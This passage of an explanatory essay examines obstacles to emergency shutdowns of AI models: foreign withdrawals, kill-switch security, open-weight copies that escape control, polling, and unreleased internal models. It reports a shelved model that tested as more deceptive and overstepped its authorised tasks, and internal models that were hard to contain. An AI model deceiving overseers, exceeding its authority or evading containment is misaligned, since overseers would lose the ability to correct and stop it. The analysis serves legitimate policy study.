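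The economic dependence extends to whole countries. In a House of Commons debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked how the government would protect public services from decisions made abroad. Onwurah gave the example of the American order that had withdrawn Fable from foreigners four days earlier. If one government orders an emergency shutdown, another country may suddenly lose a service, and its leaders may have no say in the decision.

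Defenders may also need AI in the same emergency that makes officials want to switch it off. Smith notes that researchers had used OpenAI's tools to find the October flaw in PHP, and that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. A model that was helping criminals break into computers might also be helping hospitals and banks find and repair their weaknesses, and halting it would stop both. This is a much stronger reason to keep a system running than the loss of a companion, and a company could offer it in good faith.

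Attackers could target the shutdown mechanism. Another MP in the same debate said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have let somebody disable their public transport. A device that lets a minister turn off a data centre would need good protection against enemies who wanted to use it. Such devices should therefore be built carefully, and perhaps there should be fewer of them, but a system that is causing a catastrophe would still need to be stopped.

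Disagreement about the danger would probably matter more than attachment or money alone, because it would give everyone who wanted the model back an argument they could make openly. Few people would say in public that a system should go on attacking hospitals because they love it or earn money from it. They would be much more comfortable saying that nobody has proved it was responsible. An attached user, a software company and an investor might all make this argument for different reasons, and in some cases they would be right.

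### Copies that no company controls

If the model's weights were open, people who had already downloaded it could obstruct the shutdown by ignoring the order and continuing to run their copies. They would not need to persuade anybody to restart the model.

Sourbut noted that software is easy to copy and expected people to copy AI systems while it was still unclear whether they were dangerous. Users attached to a model would have a particular reason to copy it. The #Keep4o coalition's demand for GPT-4o's weights matters more in an emergency than its demand for access through ChatGPT, because people with the weights could copy the model.

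Copies of the largest models would still need far more computing power than a home computer has, so most users would have to rent it. Officials could then order data centres to stop hosting the model. Sobel's amendment would apply to data centres as well as to individual AI systems, so it would be more useful here than a power over the developer alone. But it would not reach small models on private machines, or data centres in countries that refused to cooperate.

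Some proposals focus on large developers. Anthropic (2026) suggested covering only companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. These thresholds are a sensible way to avoid burdening small firms, but they would also leave out people and small companies running someone else's published model, whom officials would most need to reach after a shutdown of open weights.

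### What does the public think?

Americans seem to favour strict control of AI, but there is little polling evidence on their views about emergency shutdowns. The Future of Life Institute, which published Hastings-Woodhouse's article, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. It said they preferred oversight like that for medicines to industry "self-regulation".

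Regulators can take a medicine off the market as well as approve it, so people who want AI regulated like medicines might accept a power to withdraw a model. But they may have been thinking only of tests before release. Unlike those tests, a shutdown might take away something people use every day.

More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's separate proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said a ban was not the right approach. Banning a system that does not yet exist is politically easier than switching off one with millions of users, so support for the ban is a poor guide to support for a shutdown.

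The 2025 result and the earlier surveys by Anthis and colleagues cover American adults in general, not people attached to a particular model. A pollster could first ask people which chatbot they would miss most, then ask half of them whether the government should be able to halt their chosen chatbot in an emergency, and the other half whether it should be able to halt an unnamed AI system. If support were much lower among those asked about their chosen chatbot, general polls would be overstating how willing users are to accept a shutdown. The pollster should also ask how long the halt could last, because someone might accept a day without the chatbot but object to a month.

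### Models that the public has never used

Users cannot become attached to a model they have never used. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Nobody had to give up a companion or rebuild a business around a replacement, so shelving the model was much easier than withdrawing it a year after release would have been.

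The most dangerous systems may be ones that companies use only internally. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the article, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

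Resistance to halting a model that the public did not know about would come mainly from inside the company. Researchers might need the model for their work, and executives might fear that a competitor would overtake them during the pause. They would be far fewer than GPT-4o's supporters, but some of them would be making the decision. The public could not protest to save the model or pressure the company to stop it.

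Governments might also have trouble stopping it. Sobel's amendment covers AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that a company kept entirely to itself would not be covered, even if it had broken into a hospital's computers.
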